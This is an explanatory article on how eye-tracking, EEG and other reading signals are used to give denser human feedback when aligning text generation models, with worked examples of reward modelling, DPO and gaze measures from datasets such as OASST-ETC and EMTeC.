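# Dense human perception signals in the alignment of text generation models

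## Preference comparisons and what they leave out

Dense human perception signals are measurements of a person reading a text, with a separate value for every word or moment, such as the time the eyes spend on each word. Since about 2024, a few researchers have used them in alignment, the stage of training that brings a text generation model's responses closer to what people want. At this stage, developers usually have a person read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and they keep only the mark.

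A text generation model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that this training does not ensure that a model follows instructions as people meant them, and that the model also imitates toxic or false passages. So developers add a later stage in which people judge the model's own responses. Developers mostly collect comparisons, because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one.

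### From a comparison to a score

Suppose someone asks a model why the sky is blue. Response A explains the scattering of light correctly. Response B explains it equally well in other words, but one clause claims that the sky takes its colour from the sea. An annotator picks A. This produces a preference pair, two responses to one prompt with A marked as chosen and B as rejected.

That mark covers only A and B, and training needs a verdict on responses that nobody has read. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number in place of a human judgement. The link between the number and the choice is usually a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, the probability that a reader prefers A is

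$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both does not change it.

The reward model is often itself a language model, with an extra layer on top that outputs the score. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices probable, by reducing this loss on each pair:

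$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that the reader prefers A is σ(0.8) = 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 if the annotator picked A, and −log 0.31 = 1.17 if the annotator picked B. When the annotator picked A, each training step increases the difference in proportion to the predicted probability that the reader prefers B. That probability is 0.31 here and falls to about 0.02 once the difference reaches 4.

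### From scores to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model in training, known as the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores it, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring responses less so. The loop then starts again with new prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its goal as

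$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy, and β sets the price of drifting. Without the penalty the policy could wander into text on which the reward model's scores mean little.

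Two algorithms for updating the model recur in the gaze experiments. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far each update can usefully shift a token's probability, and usually uses an additional network to estimate the expected reward at each point in the response. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use that network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and credits each with its score minus the group's mean, divided by the spread of the group's scores. If four responses to the sky question score 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, the mean is 0.8 and the best response gets +0.4 before the division. In standard GRPO, every token in a response gets the same credit.

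Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF goal has a known best policy for any given reward, and turn the equation round to express the reward through that policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Z(x) is very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the difference into the pairwise loss gives the DPO objective, with y_w for the chosen and y_l for the rejected response:

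$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Say β is 0.1, and training so far has raised the log-probability of A by 3 and lowered that of B by 2. The scaled difference is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the next step pushes every token of A up and every token of B down with the same weight, 0.1 × (1 − 0.62) = 0.038. The false clause about the sea gets the same weight as the correct sentences around it.

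### What the label does not record

An annotator who knows some physics would reject B because of the clause about the sea. Another might miss the clause and pick A for its shorter sentences. Both annotators produce the same preference pair, and developers cannot tell from it which words affected each choice.

Preference labels also leave out the strength of the preference. A reader who found B badly misleading and a reader who only barely preferred A leave identical labels. With enough readers, the difference between Bradley-Terry scores measures how consistently people choose A, but not how much they care. If 69 in 100 prefer A, the fitted difference is 0.8, and if everyone preferred A very slightly, it would be enormous. Some annotation projects do ask for strength on a graded scale, as *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) describes, but the usual processing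 then reduces the answers to a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Jiang and colleagues see a general trade-off, in that relative judgements come naturally to people but carry less information than absolute ones, which are harder to collect.

The label also omits how the reader arrived at the choice, which is the starting point for *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to record crowdworkers reading model responses. Some read steadily to the end, some turned back partway to text they had already seen, and some barely read the response at all, though in a preference dataset the labels from this last group count as much as any others.

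### One bit for four hundred tokens

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a single label can contain. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how many comparisons it takes to tell two models apart, sets ties aside and treats each judgement as a binary random variable, equal to 1 with probability p. The information in such a variable is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

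which peaks at one bit when p is one half. At p = 0.69, as in the sky example, it is 0.89 bits.

A label recording which of two responses a person preferred supplies at most one bit of information, too little to identify which tokens decided the choice. Two responses of 200 tokens each contain 400 tokens. If exactly one token decided the choice, identifying it would take log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits. If any combination of tokens might have mattered, identifying the combination would take 400 bits, one for each token.

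Reward models still work because they pool many pairs. HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) used for experiments in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, has about 161,000 pairs. At one bit each, its human judgements total about 20 kilobytes. The responses contain far more information, and a reward model that starts out as a language model already represents a good deal about them, so it only has to learn from the labels which differences between responses go with being chosen. If false claims appear mostly in rejected responses, the model can learn to score such claims lower even if nobody has pointed one out. Pooling fails when two features occur together. Chang and colleagues cite earlier findings that longer responses often receive higher scores, and where length and thoroughness rise together, a reward model cannot learn from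 the labels which of the two readers wanted.

The policy meets the problem a second time. Standard RLHF hands out the reward only when the response is complete. In the notation of *RED* (2024), a method for spreading rewards over tokens, the reward from the reward model at token t is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T,\\ R(x,y) & t = T,\end{cases}$$

with T the last token. The drift penalty does apply at every token, but it contains no human judgement of the response. Working out which tokens earned or lost the final reward is the problem of credit assignment.

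Without a solution to this problem, a low score on a response with 190 harmless tokens and ten false ones leads to an update that makes all 200 less probable. The harmless tokens also appear in high-scoring responses, so the increases and decreases in their probability roughly cancel, while the false ones keep becoming less probable. This averaging takes many samples. Galliamov and colleagues attribute the large number of steps that RLHF needs partly to the sparsity of the reward, and *S2T-RLHF* (2026) adds that this sparsity can make training unstable.

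*LoRA Without Regret*, a post on efficient fine-tuning by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, compares how much information supervised training and reinforcement learning supply. Supervised training on a written answer supplies information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas the amount from an episode of reinforcement learning does not grow with length. For responses of thousands of tokens, the post estimates that supervised training supplies about 1,000 times as much information per token. In its reinforcement learning example, a model makes 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems and is rewarded for correct answers, which yields 320,000 bits in total at one bit per attempt. A reward model's score is a real number and can carry somewhat more than one bit, but this amount does not grow with the length of the response either.

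Several methods make the reward denser without collecting new human feedback. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the reward model's internal attention weights to divide its score among the tokens. This can speed up training because it gives the policy information from the reward model that it would otherwise have to learn by trial and error. But the token rewards are still based on one human choice per pair of responses. If the reward model has wrongly learned to reward length, dividing its score among the tokens will not correct that.

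### Density and perception

Researchers can get new human evidence about single words either by asking people or by measuring them while they read. A signal is dense if it has many values per response, each tied to a word or a moment, and sparse if it has one value for the whole response. A perception signal is a measurement of a person taking in a text, through eye movements, mouse movement, or brain or skin activity, made without asking for a judgement. A signal can be dense, a perception signal, or both.

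| Signal | Values per response | Origin | Dense | Perception signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | One | The reader judges | No | No |
| Highlighted span | Many: each word lies inside or outside | The reader judges | Yes | No |
| Total reading time per word | Many: a duration for each word | Measurement | Yes | Yes |
| Total time spent on a response | One duration | Measurement | No | Yes |

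Asking people for more detail can fill much of the gap without any measurement. A rating scale captures strength of preference, and an annotator who highlights the clause about the sea solves the credit assignment problem for that response more directly than any eye tracker could. But giving this feedback takes effort. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier evidence that frequent requests can make users less satisfied. Measuring readers' reactions requires no judgement from them. It is also better suited to showing how they reached a choice, because an answer given afterwards would rely on memory.

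Gaze duration alone does not show whether a reader approves of a clause, since the reader may linger on it because it is apt, hard to follow, or false. A preference comparison records which text the reader preferred, but not which words led to that choice. This is the basic reason for combining the two, and it also means that gaze adds useful evidence only if the words people look at longest tend to be the ones that decide their choice.

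Lopez-Cardona and colleagues make the stronger claim that eye tracking, unlike annotation, "does not suffer from human biases". This seems too strong, because in webcam recordings by Chang and colleagues, participants attended to different parts of the text depending on whether a response appeared on the left or right of the screen.

Many experiments also use a gaze predictor instead of recording readers' eye movements. This model estimates from the text alone how readers' eyes would move over it. Its output is dense, but it doesn't come from anyone reading that particular response, so it cannot show what an individual annotator noticed or missed.

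Researchers have not settled on a name for the subject. *Seeing Eye to AI* and Chang and colleagues use "implicit feedback", a term from search engines and recommender systems that also covers clicks. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis (2025), in *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models*, prefer "cognitive signals", which also covers brain recordings. Other papers refer simply to gaze.

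A perception signal can enter at several points in the process described above. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues feed it to the reward model as an extra input beside the text. Galliamov and colleagues also use it to divide the finished reward among the tokens. Chang and colleagues use it before running DPO, to help decide which response in a preference pair counts as chosen. *EyeMulator* (2025), a method for models that write code, uses gaze to weight individual tokens in the fine-tuning loss and adds a separate loss term that favours the tokens programmers look at. Gaze can also steer decoding, the choice of each next token, which need not involve further training.

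## What eye movements and other bodily signals measure

Every use of gaze in training depends on records of where readers' eyes stopped and for how long, whether the records are used directly or to fit a gaze predictor. When people read, their eyes rest on one spot (a fixation) and then jump to another (a saccade). *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* (Higgins, Leinenger and Rayner, 2014), a review that also covers reading, puts the average fixation in reading at 225 to 250 milliseconds and the average saccade at seven to nine letters. A saccade usually takes 20 to 50 milliseconds. People see almost nothing during it, so readers take in text only while their eyes are still.

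Readers of English mostly move their eyes from left to right, but 10–15% of their eye movements are regressions, which go back to earlier text. They also skip about 30% of the words. The whole sequence of fixations and saccades is called a scanpath.

### Five measures for each word

Two people reading the same sentence produce scanpaths of different lengths and orders, which makes them hard to average or to line up with a model's tokens. Researchers therefore usually reduce each scanpath to a few numbers per word. *CMCL 2021 Shared Task on Eye-Tracking Prediction* (Hollenstein, Chersoni and colleagues, 2021) defines five such measures, which later work on reward models also uses. All five can be computed from the invented record below, in which three people read the sentence "The sky borrows its blue from the sea."

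| Reader | Fixations in order, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Ana | sky 220, borrows 260, sky 180, borrows 210, blue 230, from 190, sea 250 |
| Ben | The 170, sky 200, borrows 240, blue 220, sea 280, borrows 190, sea 210 |
| Carla | sky 250, its 190, blue 210, sea 240 |

For the word "borrows", the five measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Definition | Ana | Ben | Carla | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
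| First fixation duration | Length of the first fixation on the word | 260 | 240 | 0 | 167 |
| Go-past time | All fixations from first reaching the word until the eyes move to its right, including those on earlier words | 260 + 180 + 210 = 650 | 240 | 0 | 297 |
| Total reading time | All fixations on the word, rereading included | 260 + 210 = 470 | 240 + 190 = 430 | 0 | 300 |
| Number of fixations | Count of fixations on the word | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
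| Fixation proportion | Share of readers who fixated the word | Yes | Yes | No | 0.67 |

Ana turned back to "sky" before going on, so her go-past time is longer than her total reading time. Ben read to the end and then returned to "borrows". His second look counts towards total reading time but not go-past time, because he had already moved to the right of the word. The two means are almost equal even though Ana and Ben reread in different ways.

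Carla skipped the word, and her zeros lower the means. The mean first fixation duration is 167 milliseconds, which is shorter than any fixation in the record, and it would be 250 without her. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) also enters skipped words as zero. Definitions also differ for words that a reader skips at first and looks at later. If Carla had gone back from "sea" to "borrows" for 200 milliseconds, her first fixation duration would be 200 by the definition of Hollenstein and colleagues. It would still be 0 in *EMTeC* (2024), a collection of eye movements on machine-generated texts, because *EMTeC* counts a first fixation only if it occurs before the reader has passed the word. Anyone who combines datasets has to check for such differences.

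Total reading time for every word, averaged over the three readers, gives the kind of dense signal that a training method can use:

| The | sky | borrows | its | blue | from | the | sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 283 | 300 | 63 | 220 | 63 | 0 | 327 |

Different eye-movement measures relate to different stages of reading. Hollenstein and colleagues associate first fixation duration with recognising a word. They associate total reading time and the number of fixations with the later step of fitting the word's meaning into the sentence.

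### What keeps the eyes on a word

Long words take longer to read. In recordings of 24 people reading model responses, *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) found an average correlation of 0.43 between word length and total reading time. The correlation was 0.39 for first fixation duration and 0.46 for the number of fixations. A correlation of 0.43 means that length alone accounts for a little under a fifth of the variation in total reading time.

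Rare words also hold the eyes longer than common ones, and unexpected words longer than predictable ones. Surprisal theory, which Hollenstein and colleagues describe as the most influential account of predictability, makes a word's processing difficulty proportional to its surprisal:

$$\text{surprisal}(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the next word after "On a clear day the sky is" has a probability of 1/2 of being "blue" and 1/1,024 of being "green". The surprisal of "blue" is 1 bit and that of "green" is 10 bits, so surprisal theory predicts ten times the processing difficulty for "green". The fixation on "green" would last less than ten times as long, because even an expected word takes some time to recognise.

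A language model computes this probability whenever it predicts the next token. Hollenstein and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Goodkind and Bicknell that the better a language model predicts text, the better its surprisal values fit human reading times. The model in training can therefore already estimate much of what gaze measures. Any evidence that gaze adds about human judgement has to come from the part of reading time that word length, frequency and surprisal don't explain.

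Sentence structure can slow readers down too. In "After the storm cleared the sky turned blue", a reader may at first take "the sky" as what the storm cleared. At "turned", that interpretation no longer works, and the reader has to pause or go back to work out the structure again. The extra time falls on "turned", although the missing comma after "cleared" caused the problem. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues use total reading time on words with several fixations as an indicator of this late reanalysis.

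Reading times depend partly on factors unrelated to the wording. Higgins and colleagues list reading skill and hard-to-read fonts among them, so the same response can produce different reading times with another reader or on another screen.

### Readers see more than the word they look at

Sharp vision covers only about two degrees of the visual field, but readers also get some information from the surrounding text. The region they can use during one fixation is called the perceptual span. To measure it, experimenters show normal text only inside a window that moves with the eyes, around the point where they rest, and replace everything else, usually with x's. They then compare reading with windows of various sizes to reading without one. According to *Auditory distraction during reading*, which describes the method, normal reading of English and similar languages requires three to four characters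 to the left of the fixation and 14 to 15 to the right.

The span extends further in the direction of reading. *Visuospatial, oculomotor, and executive reading skills evolve in elementary school* notes that it extends further to the left in Hebrew and Arabic. In Chinese, it covers one character to the left and three to the right, according to *Parafoveal Processing of Orthographic, Phonological, and Semantic Information from Chinese Characters*. The span appears to cover only the current line, although the experiments that tested this altered only the lines below. It also varies between people. *Correlational analysis of distinct contributions and overlaps* defines the span as the smallest window in which a person reads about as fast as without one. Among its 30 participants, the span averaged 8.87 letters and ranged from 2 to 18.

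Carla's eyes went from "sky" to "its". With a typical span, she could see all of "borrows" while looking at the "k" of "sky", so her zero for "borrows" does not mean she missed the word. Ben's time on "borrows" also includes some attention to the next word, because attention generally moves on shortly before the eyes do.

Experimenters can measure this head start by placing an invisible boundary in front of a target word. Other letters replace the word until the reader's eyes cross the boundary. The swap happens during the saccade, when vision is largely suppressed, so readers generally don't notice it. Higgins and colleagues report that readers spend about 30 to 50 milliseconds less on the target after a correct preview than after a false one, a difference of about 13–21% for a fixation of 240 milliseconds.

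How much of a reading time belongs to one word also depends on how readers distribute their attention, which is still disputed, as Lee and colleagues summarise. In models such as E-Z Reader, attention moves through the text one word at a time. In others, such as SWIFT, readers process several neighbouring words at once, with most attention near the fixation. Letter recognition does fall off gradually with distance from the fixation, and more steeply to the left. Lee and colleagues therefore spread each word's reading time over its neighbours before giving it to a reward model.

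### Why a long look is ambiguous

Ben looked at "sea" for 490 milliseconds, more than twice as long as he looked at "blue". He may have recognized the claim as false, doubted it, liked the image of a borrowing sky, or lost his place after going back to "borrows".

Each explanation requires a different update to the model. Training should make the claim less probable if Ben spotted an error, make the phrase more probable if he admired it, and do nothing if he merely lost his place. The duration measures how strong a reaction was, but not whether it was positive or negative.

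The rest of the scanpath can narrow the possibilities. Ben's return to "borrows" suggests that he was checking how the sentence fitted together rather than lingering idly. But a reader might go back after either suspecting an error or misunderstanding the sentence, so even a complete scanpath may not show which happened.

The reader's task also affects where they look. Higgins and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked at Ilya Repin's painting *The Unexpected Visitor*, which shows a man entering a family's room. Viewers judging how long the visitor had been away looked mostly at the faces, while those judging the family's wealth spread their fixations more widely, over furniture and clothes. Annotators checking facts will presumably look longest at different words from those judging style, and knowing the instruction makes a long look easier to interpret. Higgins and colleagues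 recommend learning about people's conscious emotional reactions by asking them.

### Whether people look longer at what they prefer

The ambiguity would matter less if people reliably looked longer at what they liked. Some evidence from outside text supports this. Higgins and colleagues report a study in which people chose businesses from pages of advertisements, and they had given considerably more attention to the advertisements they chose than to the others.

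In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a task that closely resembles preference annotation. Thirty people each judged 60 pairs of AI-generated images, for a total of 1,800 decisions. Participants saw a text prompt and both images at once, picked one image with an arrow key, and then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They had no time limit and no criteria to follow. An eye tracker recorded their gaze 250 times a second.

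For most of each decision, which took 11 seconds on average, participants divided their gaze about evenly between the images. In the last second their gaze shifted towards the image they were about to choose, and in about 80% of decisions they were looking at that image when they pressed the key. Earlier research on decisions had found the same pattern, known as the gaze cascade.

The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the choice from gaze and tested it on participants who were not in the training data. It was right 75.1% of the time, but the location of the last fixation alone predicted the choice 76% of the time. Most of the classifier's success therefore came from people looking at the image they had just decided on. Without the last fixation, accuracy fell to 67.6% (95% confidence interval 61.2% to 74.0%), compared with 50% for guessing. Over the whole decision, people looked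 at the chosen image only about 8% longer than the other one (2.30 seconds versus 2.13).

Predicting an annotator's choice with 68% accuracy is of little use when a key press already records that choice more accurately. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider it premature to train reward models from gaze without labels. Their result on confidence is more useful, because a preference label doesn't record confidence. Switches of gaze between the two images distinguished high-confidence decisions from the rest with 66.1% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for decision time alone and 55.0% for always guessing "not high". Slower decisions leave room for more switches, but the switching rate was also higher at low confidence (0.38 a second) than at high confidence (0.31). Developers could use gaze switches to give doubtful labels less weight. They could also ask for a confidence rating, as the experiment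 did, which takes one more key press.

Where people look can also change what they choose. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite experiments on this, including one from 2008 in which Armel, Beaumel and Rangel biased simple choices by manipulating how much attention people gave each option. If the same happens during annotation, a screen layout that draws the eye to one response could bias both the gaze record and the label, making them agree for a reason unrelated to the response's quality.

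For text, the evidence suggests the opposite. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that readers spent longer per word on rejected model responses than on chosen ones, with longer first fixations and more fixations per word. The effect was small. For total reading time per word, the average gap within a pair was 0.20 of the standard deviation of such gaps. If the gaps are normally distributed, the rejected response took longer per word in about 58% of pairs. In the 107 pairs on which all the assigned readers agreed, the gap was 0.26 standard deviations.

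Word length cannot explain this result, because the chosen responses had slightly longer words on average, which should have raised their reading times. Response length might explain it, because the chosen responses were also considerably longer and people may skim long answers. The original dataset's annotators supplied the labels, so the comparison does not link a reader's gaze to that reader's own choice.

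The findings on images and text are compatible because they concern different quantities. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured the total time on each option, while Lopez-Cardona and colleagues measured time per word. Readers may well have spent more total time on the chosen responses, which were longer, but less time on each word. Plausibly, total time partly reflects interest, while time per word mostly reflects effort, which counts slightly against a response. On this evidence, a method that treats every long look at a word as approval would be wrong more often than right.

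### Brain activity and skin conductance

Other bodily signals might help supply the missing sign. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. In their review of cognitive signals, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues credit EEG with high resolution in time and fMRI with high resolution in space. Skin conductance rises when excitement or stress makes a person sweat slightly.

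| Signal | Resolution in time | Resolution in space | Values for single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Milliseconds | Centimetres | Yes, if an eye tracker records when the reader reached each word |
| fMRI | Seconds | Millimetres | Only by separating overlapping responses statistically |
| Skin conductance | Seconds | None within the brain | Hardly, since a response covers several words |

Delay is the main obstacle to getting a dense signal from fMRI or skin conductance. The blood response that fMRI measures peaks around five seconds after the brain activity, and someone reading four words a second will have read another 20 words by then. Skin conductance usually takes one to three seconds to start rising. It is also ambiguous, as gaze is, because delight and annoyance can both raise it. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded it alongside eye movements while people read model responses.

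EEG is fast enough to measure responses to single words, and it can contain information about approval. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded ten people with 64 electrodes while they looked at AI-generated images and rated each as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Participants rated every image twice, and the researchers discarded trials with inconsistent answers. Their best classifier predicted the rating with 80.68% accuracy from the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the key press. This gives only one value per image, however, so the signal is sparse.

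Zhang and colleagues then used the classifier to control an image generator without changing the generator's parameters. If the classifier predicted dissatisfaction from the EEG, a second model rewrote the prompt and the generator tried again, until the classifier predicted satisfaction or the attempts ran out. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the generator, the share of images that users found satisfactory rose from 64.76% for the first image to 92.38% for the final one. The researchers did not compare the final images with images that had gone through as many rewrites without EEG, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

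Researchers have trained text generation models on EEG to reconstruct the words a person is reading. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) covers several such systems and illustrates one with the output "was a a bad good story, but it is it bad bad", which has the positive and negative words but jumbles them. These systems translate brain activity into text, but neither they nor the image system of Zhang and colleagues use it to train a text model on how readers received its responses. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems, directly on human brain data.

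## Recording readers as they judge model responses

An eye tracker outputs a long list of screen positions, but a training method needs one value for each word or token. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (Jakobi, Reich and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reading datasets, distinguishes three stages of data: raw positions, then fixations and saccades, then measures for each word. Researchers make choices at every stage that can change the reading times.

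Two laboratory datasets matter most for alignment. In OASST-ETC, people compared two responses to a prompt and chose one. In EMTeC, people read machine-generated texts without choosing between them.

### From eye positions to reading times

During calibration, the reader looks at dots in known places on the screen, and the software fits a formula that converts the camera's view of the eye into a screen position. For *EMTeC*, researchers at the University of Zurich used nine dots and accepted errors below half a degree, which is about 5 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. Readers used a chin rest to keep their heads still. For OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used five dots and repeated calibration until the error was as small as they could make it. An error of a few millimetres can place a fixation on the wrong word when words are short, and errors tend to grow during a session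 as the head shifts and the pupils change size.

The tracker then records, at regular intervals, where the eye is pointing. The *EMTeC* tracker took 2,000 samples a second and the OASST-ETC tracker took 60, or one every 17 milliseconds. At that rate, an average fixation produces about 14 samples, but a saccade of 20 to 50 milliseconds produces only one to three.

Software then groups the samples into fixations. Some algorithms look for samples that stay within a small area. Others, including the one used for *EMTeC*, calculate the eye's speed and treat unusually fast stretches as saccades. *EMTeC* sets the threshold separately for each reader and text because some recordings are noisier than others.

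The settings used to detect fixations affect which words count as skipped. Jakobi and colleagues give the example of a minimum fixation of 50 or 150 milliseconds. If a reader of the sentence "The sky borrows its blue from the sea" rests on "from" for 120 milliseconds, a 50-millisecond minimum keeps the fixation, but a 150-millisecond minimum deletes it and "from" counts as skipped. A tracker with a low sampling rate can also miss a short saccade and merge the fixations on either side of it into one long fixation.

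Merging may have affected OASST-ETC, where first fixations averaged 340 milliseconds, compared with about 222 in *EMTeC*. OASST-ETC readers also skipped 51% of words, while *EMTeC* readers skipped 31%. But the equipment is not the only possible cause. OASST-ETC readers were choosing between answers, and may have skimmed more than *EMTeC* readers, who expected a comprehension question.

Vertical drift is a gradual error that places fixations on the line above or below the one being read. One *EMTeC* recording drifted upwards near the middle of the screen and downwards at the ends of the lower lines, so no single shift could have corrected it. The researchers therefore moved misplaced fixations to the right line by hand. They also deleted glances away from the text and early jumps into the middle of it, since such jumps make all the earlier words look skipped on the first reading. Hand correction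 relies on the annotator's idea of normal reading, and the dataset includes the uncorrected fixations so others can check the corrections.

To correct drift, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues moved a fixation back to the line of the previous fixation if it appeared to land on a different line and further to the right. This rule makes sense when readers go on to a new line, because their eyes move left, but it goes wrong when they look back. Suppose the example sentence breaks after "borrows", and a reader who has reached "its" on the second line returns to "borrows" at the end of the first. The eyes move up and to the right, so the rule treats the movement as drift and assigns the fixation to "from", directly below "borrows". This removes a sign that the reader was checking the sentence and adds reading time to a preposition.

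Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took screenshots, located the words with text recognition software, and assigned each fixation to the nearest word. They discarded fixations too far from any text, as well as each reader's initial fixations, which often fell on the cross that had marked where to look before the response appeared. They used the gaze on that cross to calculate an offset for correcting the whole response, and applied it only if it brought the fixations closer to words on average. This test can miss a shift of exactly one line, because the shifted fixations are also close to words.

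When several people had read the same response, the researchers averaged their times. Averaging reduces individual quirks, but it can also hide the reaction of the one reader who noticed a problem. In the invented record from earlier, Ben spent 490 milliseconds on the false word "sea", while Ana and Carla spent 250 and 240. The average is 327 milliseconds, not much longer than the 300 for "borrows".

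Finally, a language model may split a word into several tokens. If it splits "borrows" into "borrow" and "s", there are at least three ways to distribute the 300 milliseconds:

| Method | borrow | s | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it all to the first token | 300 | 0 | The ending looks skipped |
| Copy it to every token | 300 | 300 | The word's total time doubles |
| Divide it by number of letters | 257 | 43 | The tracker never measured this division |

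Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used a gaze predictor that follows the first method. *EMTeC* includes identifiers that match each word to its tokens, but users still have to choose how to divide the time among those tokens.

### Chosen and rejected responses in OASST-ETC

Twenty-six people took part in OASST-ETC, all with at least a Master's degree from an institution that taught mainly in English. The researchers dropped two for poor gaze data, leaving 24. They used 360 English prompts from OASST1, a public dataset in which volunteers had already ranked the responses. For each prompt, the researchers picked the two responses furthest apart in the ranking.

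Three people worked on each of eight sets of 45 prompts. Each person judged 30 prompts and could skip up to 15 on subjects they knew too little about. After reading a prompt, they read and rated the first response before seeing the second, then read and rated the second and chose between them. Gaze on the first response therefore cannot reflect a comparison with the second, or include the late shift towards the preferred option that Papadopoulos and colleagues observed when both images were on the screen.

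The final dataset covers 652 of the 720 responses. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe 214 of these, or 107 pairs, as "unanimous annotated". This probably means that all three readers judged the pair, whether or not they chose the same response, although the wording suggests that they did. A caption in the appendix describes the matching subset as trials read by three participants. The number also fits, because if each person judges a random two-thirds of the prompts, all three will judge (2/3)³ of them, or about 107 of 360.

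The table below shows how far rejected responses exceeded chosen ones on each measure, in standard deviations of the difference within pairs.

| Measure per word | All 326 pairs | The 107 "unanimous" pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| First fixation duration | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Number of fixations | 0.17 | 0.25 |

All six gaps are statistically significant. If "unanimous" means that three people read the pair, the slightly larger gaps in that column probably come from averaging over more readers rather than from agreement about which response is better.

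However, the readers' own choices matched the OASST1 labels that determined "chosen" and "rejected" in only 58% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement ranged from 42% to 70% across the eight sets, even though the researchers had picked pairs that should have been easy to tell apart.

This mismatch makes it unlikely that the gaps mainly reflect the readers' own preferences. Suppose people read more slowly only when they are going to reject a response. Because the label matches their choice 58% of the time, sorting by label would preserve just 16% of the true gap (58% minus 42%). A measured gap of 0.20 standard deviations would then require a true gap of more than one standard deviation, which seems implausibly large. More likely, the responses labeled as rejected had features that slowed all readers, including those who preferred them.

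Spelling mistakes could be one such feature. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe the responses as generated by language models, but they also describe OASST1 as a human-generated dataset, and one response in their paper contains "Unites states" and "Wikipeda". Mistakes like these slow reading and presumably lower a response's rank. The results may therefore apply less to fluent model output, which rarely has such errors. Skin conductance hardly differed, averaging 3.06 microsiemens for chosen responses and 3.05 for rejected ones.

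### Gaze compared with attention inside language models

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also asked whether language models emphasise the same words as readers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token takes in information from other tokens, and attention weights determine how much it takes from each. The researchers added up the attention each word received in a given layer. They calculated the rank correlation between these totals and gaze, which is high if the words that receive the most attention are also the ones people look at longest.

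Total reading time and the number of fixations correlated with model attention more strongly than first fixation duration did. The highest correlations came from BERT and RoBERTa, older models that process text in both directions and are not normally used to generate it. In models that generate text, the correlation was usually weak in the early layers and strongest in the middle and upper layers.

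Alignment training did not bring model attention closer to readers' gaze. Attention in the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 generally correlated better with gaze than attention in either its instruction-tuned version or a reward model built on it. The three reward models in the study correlated better when they received the prompt along with the response, as the human readers had. Text-generating models showed clearer differences between chosen and rejected responses than BERT-type models, some of which matched readers better on rejected responses.

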